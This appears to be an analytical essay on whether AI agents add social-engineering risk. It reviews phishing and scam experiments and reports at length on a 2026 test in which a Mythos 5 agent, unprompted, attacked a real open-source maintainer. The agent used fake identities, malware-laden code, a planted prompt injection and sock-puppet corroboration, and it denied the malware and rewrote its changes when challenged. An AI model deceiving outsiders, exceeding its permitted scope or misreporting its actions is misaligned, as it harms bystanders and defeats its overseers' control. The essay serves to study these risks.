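# AI agents and social engineering: is it a new risk, and is zero-day discovery the real threshold?

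## What is being disputed, and what do the terms mean?

Social engineering means using deception or pressure to get a person to do something that helps an attacker. Con artists did it long before computers, and it is still a common way to get into an organisation, for example through a false invoice, an email that seems to come from the boss, or a phone call from someone who claims to work in IT. AI agents can now do some of this work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one.

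Security specialists disagree about how much AI agents change social engineering. Some see an old attack carried out with a new tool, and others see a new danger. Part of the disagreement is about which AI ability should change people's minds. The usual candidate is the ability to find and exploit software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, which does not involve deceiving people.

### A phone call and an exploit

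Suppose a caller wants to read a company's email. He learns from the staff page and a social network that a finance manager is at a conference abroad. He calls the help desk posing as the manager, says he has lost his phone and has to present to the board in ten minutes, and asks for a new password. The technician wants to help and reads one out, so the caller gets a password without exploiting a flaw in any program.

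The caller followed a playbook, a known sequence of moves: research the target, invent an identity, create urgency, and make the request. Hardly any of it depends on the company, so attackers can reuse it on others. Spear phishing applies the same moves in a deceptive message written for one person, whereas ordinary phishing sends much the same message to thousands. One definition in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is narrower and covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The wider meaning suits agents better, because an attacker may want a payment or an approval rather than information.

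Attacks on software instead use flaws in programs. An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a flaw into an effect the attacker wants, such as running their own program on someone else's server. A flaw is a zero-day while the people who could fix it don't know about it, so no patch exists. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers flaws in hardware and firmware. Once a flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, usually with a patch that many users have not installed.

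The technician could have stopped the caller by ringing the manager back on a number from the staff directory. But employees may have no way to stop an attack that uses a zero-day in the company's mail server. The attacker sends the server malformed data, and it runs his code without anyone clicking on or approving anything. With an n-day, somebody could at least have installed the patch.

In practice the two kinds of attack mix. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical administrator who likes model trains. An AI system works this out from her online profile, an advertisement for a train sale appears in her feed, and the brochure she requests carries an exploit made for her. The exploit does the damage, but only after the lure has persuaded her to open the file. So although a zero-day attack may not need anyone to make a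 mistake, some still do.

Attackers had automated both technical exploitation and social engineering before generative AI arrived. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, has an example of each. WannaCry spread between networks through an exploit in a common file-sharing protocol, without human direction. Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, spread by deception. It stole each victim's mailbox and contact list and sent malicious emails to people who already trusted the sender. Later versions looked for conversations the victim hadn't answered and replied in the victim's name. Any comparison between AI agents and "human attackers" therefore has to assume that the humans already automate much of their work.

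### Two claims, mostly with different supporters

The disputed position has two parts. Claim A is that an agent following a common social-engineering playbook adds no risk beyond what human attackers already pose. Claim B is that this assessment should change when AI finds zero-days on its own. A person can hold either claim without the other, so it would be a mistake to attribute both to a single group.

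MalwareTech comes close to A, saying that AI "just automates existing and well-documented attack techniques", and rejects B, calling both zero-days and AI-powered attackers "a distraction" from basic defences. Luke McNamara, an analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, leans the same way on A in an undated Computer Weekly interview, *Google: Don't get distracted by AI, focus on real cyber threats*. He said that phishing was "incredibly effective" before the AI boom and that defenders should worry about techniques more than tools. He was unsure whether AI would lift novices to the level of the best hacking groups, and had not yet seen this happen. In Computer Weekly's *ESET: Don't fear the 'AI Terminator', but prepare for agent risks*, Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET said that criminals use AI to draft phishing emails and hunt for stolen credentials, but have so many easy targets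 that they do not need autonomous attacks.

These remarks support a weaker claim than A, that attackers seldom use agents or do not need them. That is a fact about adoption and can change within months, whereas A concerns what an agent adds when an attacker uses one. Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025) already mixed the two. In it, the incident-response firm Mandiant reported that it had mostly seen attackers use AI for phishing emails and research on targets, while other experts expected autonomous malware in state attacks within two years. Mandiant's observation was good evidence about early 2025 but is little evidence of what a later agent can do.

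The reasoning behind B appears most plainly in *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. It argues that only specialists have the skill and time to find zero-days, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would let anyone do it cheaply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious. According to Intertek's *NCSC assesses impact of AI on cyber threats to 2027*, the centre expects more zero-day discovery by 2027 from advanced attackers who can already adapt AI to the purpose, not from attackers in general. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives a related but broader warning of a tipping point at which agents rival elite hackers and defenders lose the time they used to have to patch a flaw after it became known. The loss of patching time concerns n-days rather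 than zero-days.

Mikko Hyppönen, a Finnish security researcher, does not hold both of the disputed claims, that automated deception adds nothing and that zero-day discovery is the real threshold. In SC Magazine UK, he doubted how dangerous deepfakes had been so far and pointed to AI that finds zero-days. But he had also warned about "deep scams", in which automation expands the number of targets "from a handful to endless", as The Next Web (2024) put it.

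A and B seem to belong together because of a premise that is only half right: many people can lie on the telephone but few can find a flaw in a mail server, so AI adds little to the supply of liars and a great deal to the supply of flaw-finders. Careful liars have always been scarce too. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that the most advanced spear phishing needs a lot of skilled labour, since somebody has to pick a valuable target, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. The half about flaw-finders is also in doubt. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, about a zero-day exploit that Google believes someone developed with AI assistance, argues that the novelty lies in handing broad judgement to machines that act at machine speed.

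### Measuring what AI adds

Claim A is a statement about marginal risk, the harm a technology adds to what attackers could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the idea its standard form in this debate. They were writing about models whose weights anyone can download, and they asked how much risk such models add relative to older technologies, closed models or some other stated reference point. Their procedure has six steps:

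1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the technology.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Produce evidence of the added risk, given that starting point.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step is especially important for deception. According to the paper, email filters catch spear phishing whether a human or an AI wrote it. To the extent that they do, AI-written spear phishing adds no risk. This supports A, but only for email, because a filter can't help a technician who is dealing with a caller on the phone.

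When Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps, they judged six incomplete. The one on spear phishing lacked both an account of existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Their own preliminary conclusion on automated vulnerability detection was that open models added little risk. They reached it in February 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with such a model, and they assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Their method has held up better than that conclusion, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses marginal risk as its working concept. It also criticises most evaluations for failing to measure models systematically against a baseline.

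If *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* the share that succeed and *L* the average loss from each success, then expected annual harm is *N* × *p* × *L*. The marginal risk from agents is the difference between this product with and without them. Technique is not a term in the product, so two attacks that use the same methods can differ enormously in the harm they do over a year.

### Four meanings of "new"

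Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways. First, existing threats would expand because more people could carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. Their main example was spear phishing, where an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. Second, new threats would appear because AI can do things no human can, such as steer every drone in a swarm, and because AI systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

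Under this classification, both deception and hacking can be new. The novel attacks the authors expected included voice imitation, which exploits people, and automated hacking, which exploits software. To test claim A, it helps to separate four things people mean when they call an attack new.

**A new technique.** A is most likely to be right if "new" means a new technique. The NCSC expects AI to raise the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". But whether a technique counts as new depends on how finely it is described. Cloning a colleague's voice is new, but it is also a way of impersonating a colleague, which is very old. Since A is about playbooks, it is fairer to use the broader description, under which voice cloning improves an old technique.

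An agent could use only familiar moves and still have **a higher success rate** (*p*), fooling a larger share of the people it approaches, perhaps because it has read everything they ever posted. Only experiments on people can establish this, and they have to compare the agent with competent human attackers working on similar targets, since a clumsy mass email is too easy to beat.

Lowering the cost of each attempt makes more people worth targeting. An attacker who spends *c* per attempt, succeeds with probability *p* and gains *G* from each success makes money on average only when *p* × *G* is greater than *c*. If, for illustration, one attempt in twenty works and each takes $50 of somebody's time, only victims worth more than $1,000 are profitable. At 50 cents an attempt, the threshold falls to $10. Even with the same message and success rate, the number of attempts can grow many times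 over, as attackers approach people who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues made the same argument in words.

Warnings about AI often run these meanings together. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, quoted in Science News' *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?*, said that adversaries already use AI to move "faster and more effectively", which combines a claim about speed with a claim about success. Zain Javed, chief technology officer of the security firm Citation Cyber, was more specific in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026). He said that an agent does not tire after a refusal, does in minutes the research that used to take a human attacker days, and can use a second account to corroborate its own claims. Human swindlers have long used accomplices to vouch for them, so the technique is not new. If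 Javed is right, the new part is that it takes less time and effort, and possibly that it succeeds more often. However, this is one expert's opinion, prompted by an attempt that failed.

**An attack that no human intended.** In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented false identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). CRN's trade-press analysis, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, identifies "without specific prompting" as the key words in the institute's disclosure.

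The frameworks above don't cover this kind of case. Brundage and colleagues considered only attacks that a person or organisation means to carry out, and Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, starting with who the attacker is. Claim A doesn't cover it either, because it compares the agent with human attackers, and here no human was attacking anyone. A better comparison would be with a human security tester given the same exercise, who would be expected to know that strangers on the internet were not part of it. If *N* is estimated from how many criminals might adopt agents and what they would save by doing so, it omits these attempts.

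## What happened when an AI agent tried to deceive a software maintainer?

AISI's test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, and retrieve a piece of protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026, with seven models and two versions of the range. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to approved cybersecurity users, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

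Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that these are counts, not rates, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Comparing the number of runs in which each model overstepped is slightly better. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and account details in public on GitHub, the website where programmers publish and review code, and agents in later runs found and used them. Most of the 19 actions trace back to a single Mythos 5 agent.

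### Thirty-four and a half hours

That agent had failed to get into the range by other means, so it searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise's fictional setting. One project matched by coincidence, and through it the agent found a second developer, whose email domain happened to appear in the test network's records. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent decided to corrupt the software one of them maintained, wait for a machine inside the range to install the update, and take over that machine. The Hacker News called its reasoning "wrong at every link". The plan would have been a supply-chain attack, which harms a program's users by corrupting the program or something it depends on.

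The agent collected both developers' email addresses and studied their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. Then it opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer has to approve. The change fixed a real bug but hid code that would download malware. Anyone who later installed the software would have received the malware too.

The agent also approached people outside GitHub. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding counts five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious files, and in the other three the agent tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it. On another of the developer's projects, it filed a bug report containing a prompt injection, hidden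 text meant to make AI coding assistants carry out an attacker's instructions.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the attack and publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, swapped the malicious code for a new version, rewrote the record of its changes, and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing.

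Next, the agent used a sock puppet, a false account posing as an independent person, to say it had reviewed the code and seen nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

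Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt himself after reading the replies from both accounts. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to help analyse it. Gooding writes that one such test briefly let the agent run commands inside the isolated environment, but that the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords. The maintainer closed the pull request. AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

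### What the test allowed

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers place around a model to block help with attacks. The public cannot get either model in this configuration. No one had told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary, and their instructions did not rule out social engineering. AISI said such a rule had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

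Some prompts also contained a mistake. Agents on the harder version of the range received the instructions for the easier one, which put off limits the machine they were supposed to enter through. An agent could reasonably conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI points out in reply that in some runs agents overstepped even with the correct instructions. But according to Gooding, the two most serious Mythos 5 runs both had the faulty prompt, so AISI's evidence from correct prompts concerns milder behaviour. The incident shows that an agent can resort to deceiving a stranger when it is stuck, but it is weaker evidence about what the same agent would do with a task it could solve.

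### Did the agent treat the maintainer as a real person?

In August AISI could not say whether the agent understood that the developers it targeted were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". Even so, the agent seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

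In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this. Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. With each version, they either let the model continue using simulated tools, so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

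After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 additions, the full set, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

A lack of information therefore cannot be the main explanation. When asked, the model could correctly say that the maintainer was a real outsider, but this had little influence on what it did while pursuing the task. A human security tester who told his employer the same thing and then attacked the maintainer anyway could not credibly claim to have been confused.

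Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For instance, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. It also argued, circularly, that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. Sometimes it cited the year, 2026, which was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

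The Decoder reports a compatible explanation from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model may learn separate habits for different kinds of task. If it recognises a hacking exercise as the kind where only completion earns a reward, the caution it learned elsewhere may not carry over. This would explain the mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its actions, but it is only a hypothesis so far.

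The follow-up relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Because the trials started when the agent already had a plan, they measured how readily a model abandons an attack, not how often it produces a plan for one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was due to review the incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in October that AISI was sharing the transcripts with it. METR does not appear to have published its review, so the detailed analyses so far come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model.

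### The same moves at XZ Utils

Open-source maintainers had seen most of this before. From 2021 to 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan worked their way into XZ Utils, a data-compression package that popular versions of Linux include, and planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, aimed at the program that handles remote logins. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, reconstructs the persona's history from public records of its contributions. The comparison with the Mythos 5 agent looks like this:

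| Move | XZ Utils | Mythos 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| False identities | "Jia Tan", in a campaign that also used sock puppets | Several GitHub accounts and invented email senders |
| Pressure | Emails urging the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to appoint another maintainer | Comments and messages urging the maintainer to accept one change |
| Patience | Just over three years from the first account to the backdoor | 34.5 hours |
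| Contributions | A large body of useful work, most of it still in the code | One real bug fix with malware inside |
| Position gained | Project member who could publish without review | None |
| Discovery | Five weeks after release, by an engineer investigating slow logins | Before acceptance, by a student who examined the code |

The XZ operator was much better at deceiving maintainers. They created the Jia Tan account in January 2021 and first used it to contribute to other projects. They started contributing to XZ in January 2022, and that December they approved one of their own changes without another reviewer. They went on to do this 24 times. By February 2024, when the backdoor was released, the attacker had no reviewer left to deceive. Andres Freund of Microsoft, who found the backdoor, did not consider himself a security researcher and at first thought he was looking at an ordinary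 performance problem.

The Mythos 5 agent had no such standing and tried to manufacture it in a day and a half. It also chose a poor target. XZ justified three years' work because so many systems depend on it, while the agent targeted a small hobby project whose releases had only a few downloads each. The agent attempted the same kind of operation in far less time and failed, so the incident does not show an AI system matching the best human operation of this type.

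The agents used familiar tactics when they invented a person, recruited an accomplice to vouch for him, hid the harmful part in something useful and denied everything when caught. They also planted instructions for other people's AI assistants and left notes for agents in other runs, which have no counterpart in the XZ case. But neither of these got the malicious code accepted, and the planted instructions were meant to mislead software rather than a person.

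The more important difference is that somebody decided to deceive Lasse Collin, while nobody at AISI or Anthropic decided to deceive the maintainer in July 2026 or asked an agent to do so.

### How people have read the incident

AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". The first two words are hard to dispute, since the behaviour lasted 34.5 hours. "New" refers to AISI's own experience. In the technical report, which Gooding quotes, AISI explains that it had never before seen an agent deceive a real person this seriously, outside a simulation, without being prompted to. The claim of novelty depends mostly on the lack of a prompt. The Decoder recalls an earlier case in which an AI system ran a smear campaign against an open-source developer who had refused its code, but a human was at least partly behind that campaign.

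Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the incident less mysterious. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet a goal as literally stated but defeat its purpose, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Willison, a software developer, also found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that the system had internet access and the classifiers were off.

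AISI did create the opportunity, but the set-up explains only part of what happened. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If being asked to hack were enough, we would expect the other models to have attacked about as often. Something about Mythos 5 made a difference, which suggests that developers can influence this behaviour.

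Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, thinks such behaviour may be difficult to prevent. He argues that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several companies despite their "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. In a partial test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The models began with a history of failed attempts but no plan for the attack.

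| Model | Developer | Trials with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Six of the eight models made at least one attempt, which supports Hobbhahn's view that the problem is widespread. The results are less clear on whether it is hard to fix. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. This may be because the company largely fixed the problem, or because the models learned to recognise the test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned one in only 2% of its trials. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not reassuring either, because it mostly cited a practical obstacle, rather than the harm, as its reason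 for stopping. Astra's rate of 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because in 89% of its trials it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's incidents as the same. OpenAI's agents escaped containment before breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, whereas earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI's by design. Martin said "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored", and that "you just don't test without monitoring."

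This convincingly explains why the attack went on for so long, and AISI concedes that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Monitoring is less certain as a general remedy, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may miss an attack if that reasoning makes it look legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because of the model's faulty reasoning. Anthropic says that its internal systems would have flagged the AISI behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both claims may be true, since the incidents differed, but AISI was not running those systems in July and Anthropic's claim is untested.

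The four readings conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and Martin explain how the agent got the opportunity and why nobody stopped it sooner. Hobbhahn focuses on why the agent took it, which the replays suggest is a separate question.

### A new risk, or a new cause of an old one?

Anyone who installed the corrupted software would have had malware on their computer, just as they would after an attack by a human criminal. In that sense the risk is old, though an AI agent is a new cause. The lack of intent doesn't remove human responsibility either. Martin says of agents in general that people create them and give them their tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that".

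A new cause can still add to the total harm. In the product *N* × *p* × *L*, the number of attempts *N* used to depend on how many people wanted to deceive someone and could afford to try. There is now a second contribution:

*N* = *A* + *R* × *q*

Here *A* is the number of attempts that people intend, *R* is the number of runs in which an agent has the tools and access to contact outsiders, and *q* is the share of those runs in which the agent tries to deceive one. *R* can be enormous because it grows with ordinary business use, not with crime. If, for illustration, companies made a billion such runs a year and the agent tried to deceive someone in one of every million, there would be 1,000 attempts that no person intended.

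The victims would differ too. The agent spent days on a hobby project with a handful of downloads because of a coincidence in a keyword search. No attacker looking for a profit would have done that.

The missing intent therefore adds a source of harm, but not a new kind of harm. The AISI incident is no evidence against claim A if A means only that an agent used by a criminal follows the criminal's old methods. But if A means that agents add no risk of deception beyond what human attackers already pose, it is false whenever *R* × *q* is greater than zero, unless agents displace an equal number of human attempts, which there is no reason to expect.

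How much this matters depends on *q*, which we can't estimate from this incident. There was one full attempt at a supply-chain attack in 122 runs, but those runs were hacking exercises with the filters off, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. However, the mistake that accompanied the attack, thinking that real activity was a simulation, does occur elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model doing real work inside the company showed signs of this 0.76% of the time.

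## Do AI agents deceive people better than human attackers do?

The answer depends on the success rate, *p*. We can't learn much about *p* from the single failed attempt on the software maintainer, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments on people.

So far, AI clearly outperforms mass phishing but does not consistently outperform skilled humans. AI-written emails did as well as an expert email in a small trial, but much worse than individually written human emails in a large one. Over a week of chatting, an AI agent won more trust than the humans it was compared with, who were not experienced fraudsters.

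### Four kinds of phishing email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received an ordinary spam message, and the second received an email that human experts had written using established rules of persuasion. The third received an email produced entirely by an AI tool. The fourth also received an email produced by the tool, but a human could correct the tool's work before the email was sent.

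The tool searched the web for public facts about each target, usually stopping after two to five sources, and condensed them into a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a message to fit the profile, such as an invitation to collaborate on a subject the person had published on. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%. However, participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find than strangers.

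The published percentages imply the counts below. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval for each click rate, which is roughly the range of true rates that fits the data.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

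Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed "on par with human experts". The AI and the experts tied, but with groups this small, a tie is weak evidence that they are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 26 in the AI's. The researchers would have needed about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The trial gives much stronger evidence that the AI's emails beat the spam message, since even the low end of the 95% interval for that comparison is a 17-point lead.

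The results also don't show that human help improved the AI's emails. Each AI group produced 14 clicks, and the click rates differ by two points only because one group had one more member.

The human experts also wrote only one email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, for everyone in their group, whereas the AI tailored each message to its recipient. So the trial did not compare the AI with a human who had studied each target. In addition, a formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 expert emails extended the link over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The mistake may have helped the experts by drawing attention to the link, but the numbers are too small to tell.

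Phishing emails written by human experts had a 54% click rate in this trial. Trade-press accounts sometimes give the human rate as 12%, which makes the AI look more than four times as good as a human attacker, but 12% is the rate for the control email. The researchers made that email by taking spam from their own inboxes and toning it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The result was an advertisement for a $320 research workshop. In the published text, the workshop starts in February 2024, while the experts' email gives a deadline in November 2024. If all the emails went out at around the same time, the control email was advertising a workshop that had finished months earlier.

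The claim that AI has recently caught up is based on an earlier experiment. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier, Vishwanath and two others tested emails on 112 people. Click rates were 30–44% for AI-written emails and 69–79% for emails that followed human-designed rules. In the 2024 trial, the AI's rate was higher, but the experts' rate was also 15 to 25 points lower. Better AI can't explain that drop, though different participants or a weaker expert email could. Heiding and colleagues nevertheless drew a straight line through the two years' results and projected that AI would soon overtake human experts. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates for the same number of participants, so it does not test that projection.

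### A larger trial that humans won

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security-awareness training. Emails personalised by humans had a click rate of 24.2%, more than twice the 10.0% for emails personalised by an AI. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%.

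This result may differ from the tie in the smaller trial because both the human and the AI attackers were different. Here the humans wrote each email for one recipient, unlike the experts in Heiding's trial. The AI had less to work with, since it started from an email address, read only the first five search results, and used freely available models running on the researchers' own machines. Czybik and colleagues chose this set-up to represent an attacker who avoids commercial AI services, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what AI can do. Their click rates are the better guide to what happens in a real workplace, but a stronger model might have narrowed the gap with the humans.

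In other large trials, AI performed closer to human writers. Czybik and colleagues review several, including *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), in which Bethany and colleagues tested about 9,000 university employees and found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones. Weinz and colleagues sent emails to more than 36,000 people at organisations of different sizes, and the AI-written ones sometimes beat conventional phishing. But both teams used standard messages rather than tailoring them to each recipient, so they did not test the skill that makes the best human attackers scarce.

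Whether AI raises the success rate therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without it. In Czybik's trial, switching to AI would raise the click rate from 3.9% to 10.0% for an attacker who would otherwise have sent everyone the same message, but lower it from 24.2% to 10.0% for a skilled attacker who would have written each email himself. The trial supports claim A if we compare AI with the best human attackers, but counts against it if we compare AI with the far more common senders of generic phishing.

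Security companies publish more dramatic figures. According to Czybik and colleagues, Barracuda Networks links 66% of data breaches to spear phishing, which makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails. This estimate comes from a company that sells email security. Even if it is right, it covers all spear phishing, so it can't show whether AI or humans do it better.

Personalisation can make emails more effective, but it can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each of 180 American workers. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when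 the request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use.

This may partly explain why humans did better in the university trial, since a person is more likely to notice that a search result is about somebody else. Francia and colleagues did not test that explanation, because an AI wrote all their emails. Their participants also knew that every message was simulated phishing, and had supplied the personal details themselves. The study recorded what participants said they would do, and nobody had to spot the phishing among real work emails.

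### Older people and telephone calls

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and twelve volunteers (11%, with a 95% interval of about 6–18%) clicked on at least one.

The lower rate doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students. The published example offers free coffee at a charity event and contains nothing about the recipient except a name, while the AI in the 2024 trial had researched each target. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them cautious. Since no human wrote competing emails, the trial doesn't show whether AI or human attackers deceive older people better.

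Experiments on voice phishing, or vishing, have similar gaps. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners could not reliably distinguish AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. They often mistook AI voices with breathing and hesitation for human ones, and monotonous human voices for AI. An artificial voice is therefore unlikely to give a caller away. But these listeners were judging recorded clips, whereas a help-desk technician has to decide whether to reset a password, and may refuse even a caller who sounds human.

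*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system built from commercially available AI services that holds phone conversations on its own and tries to extract sensitive information. The researchers tested it on four groups of volunteers, each given more information than the last about the risks of vishing. Comparing the groups shows how much a warning protects people from an AI caller. Testing whether the AI deceives people better than a human con artist would require giving both the same script and the same kind of target.

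### A week of friendly messages

Some frauds depend on a relationship rather than a single request. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts somebody online for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building part.

Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent had an invented life story and a daily agenda modelled on real scammers' playbooks. It broke its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. It denied being an AI if asked. The human partners followed similar instructions. On the last day,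 each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores (p < 0.01) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One participant called the AI "a very good listener". Some suspected at times that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

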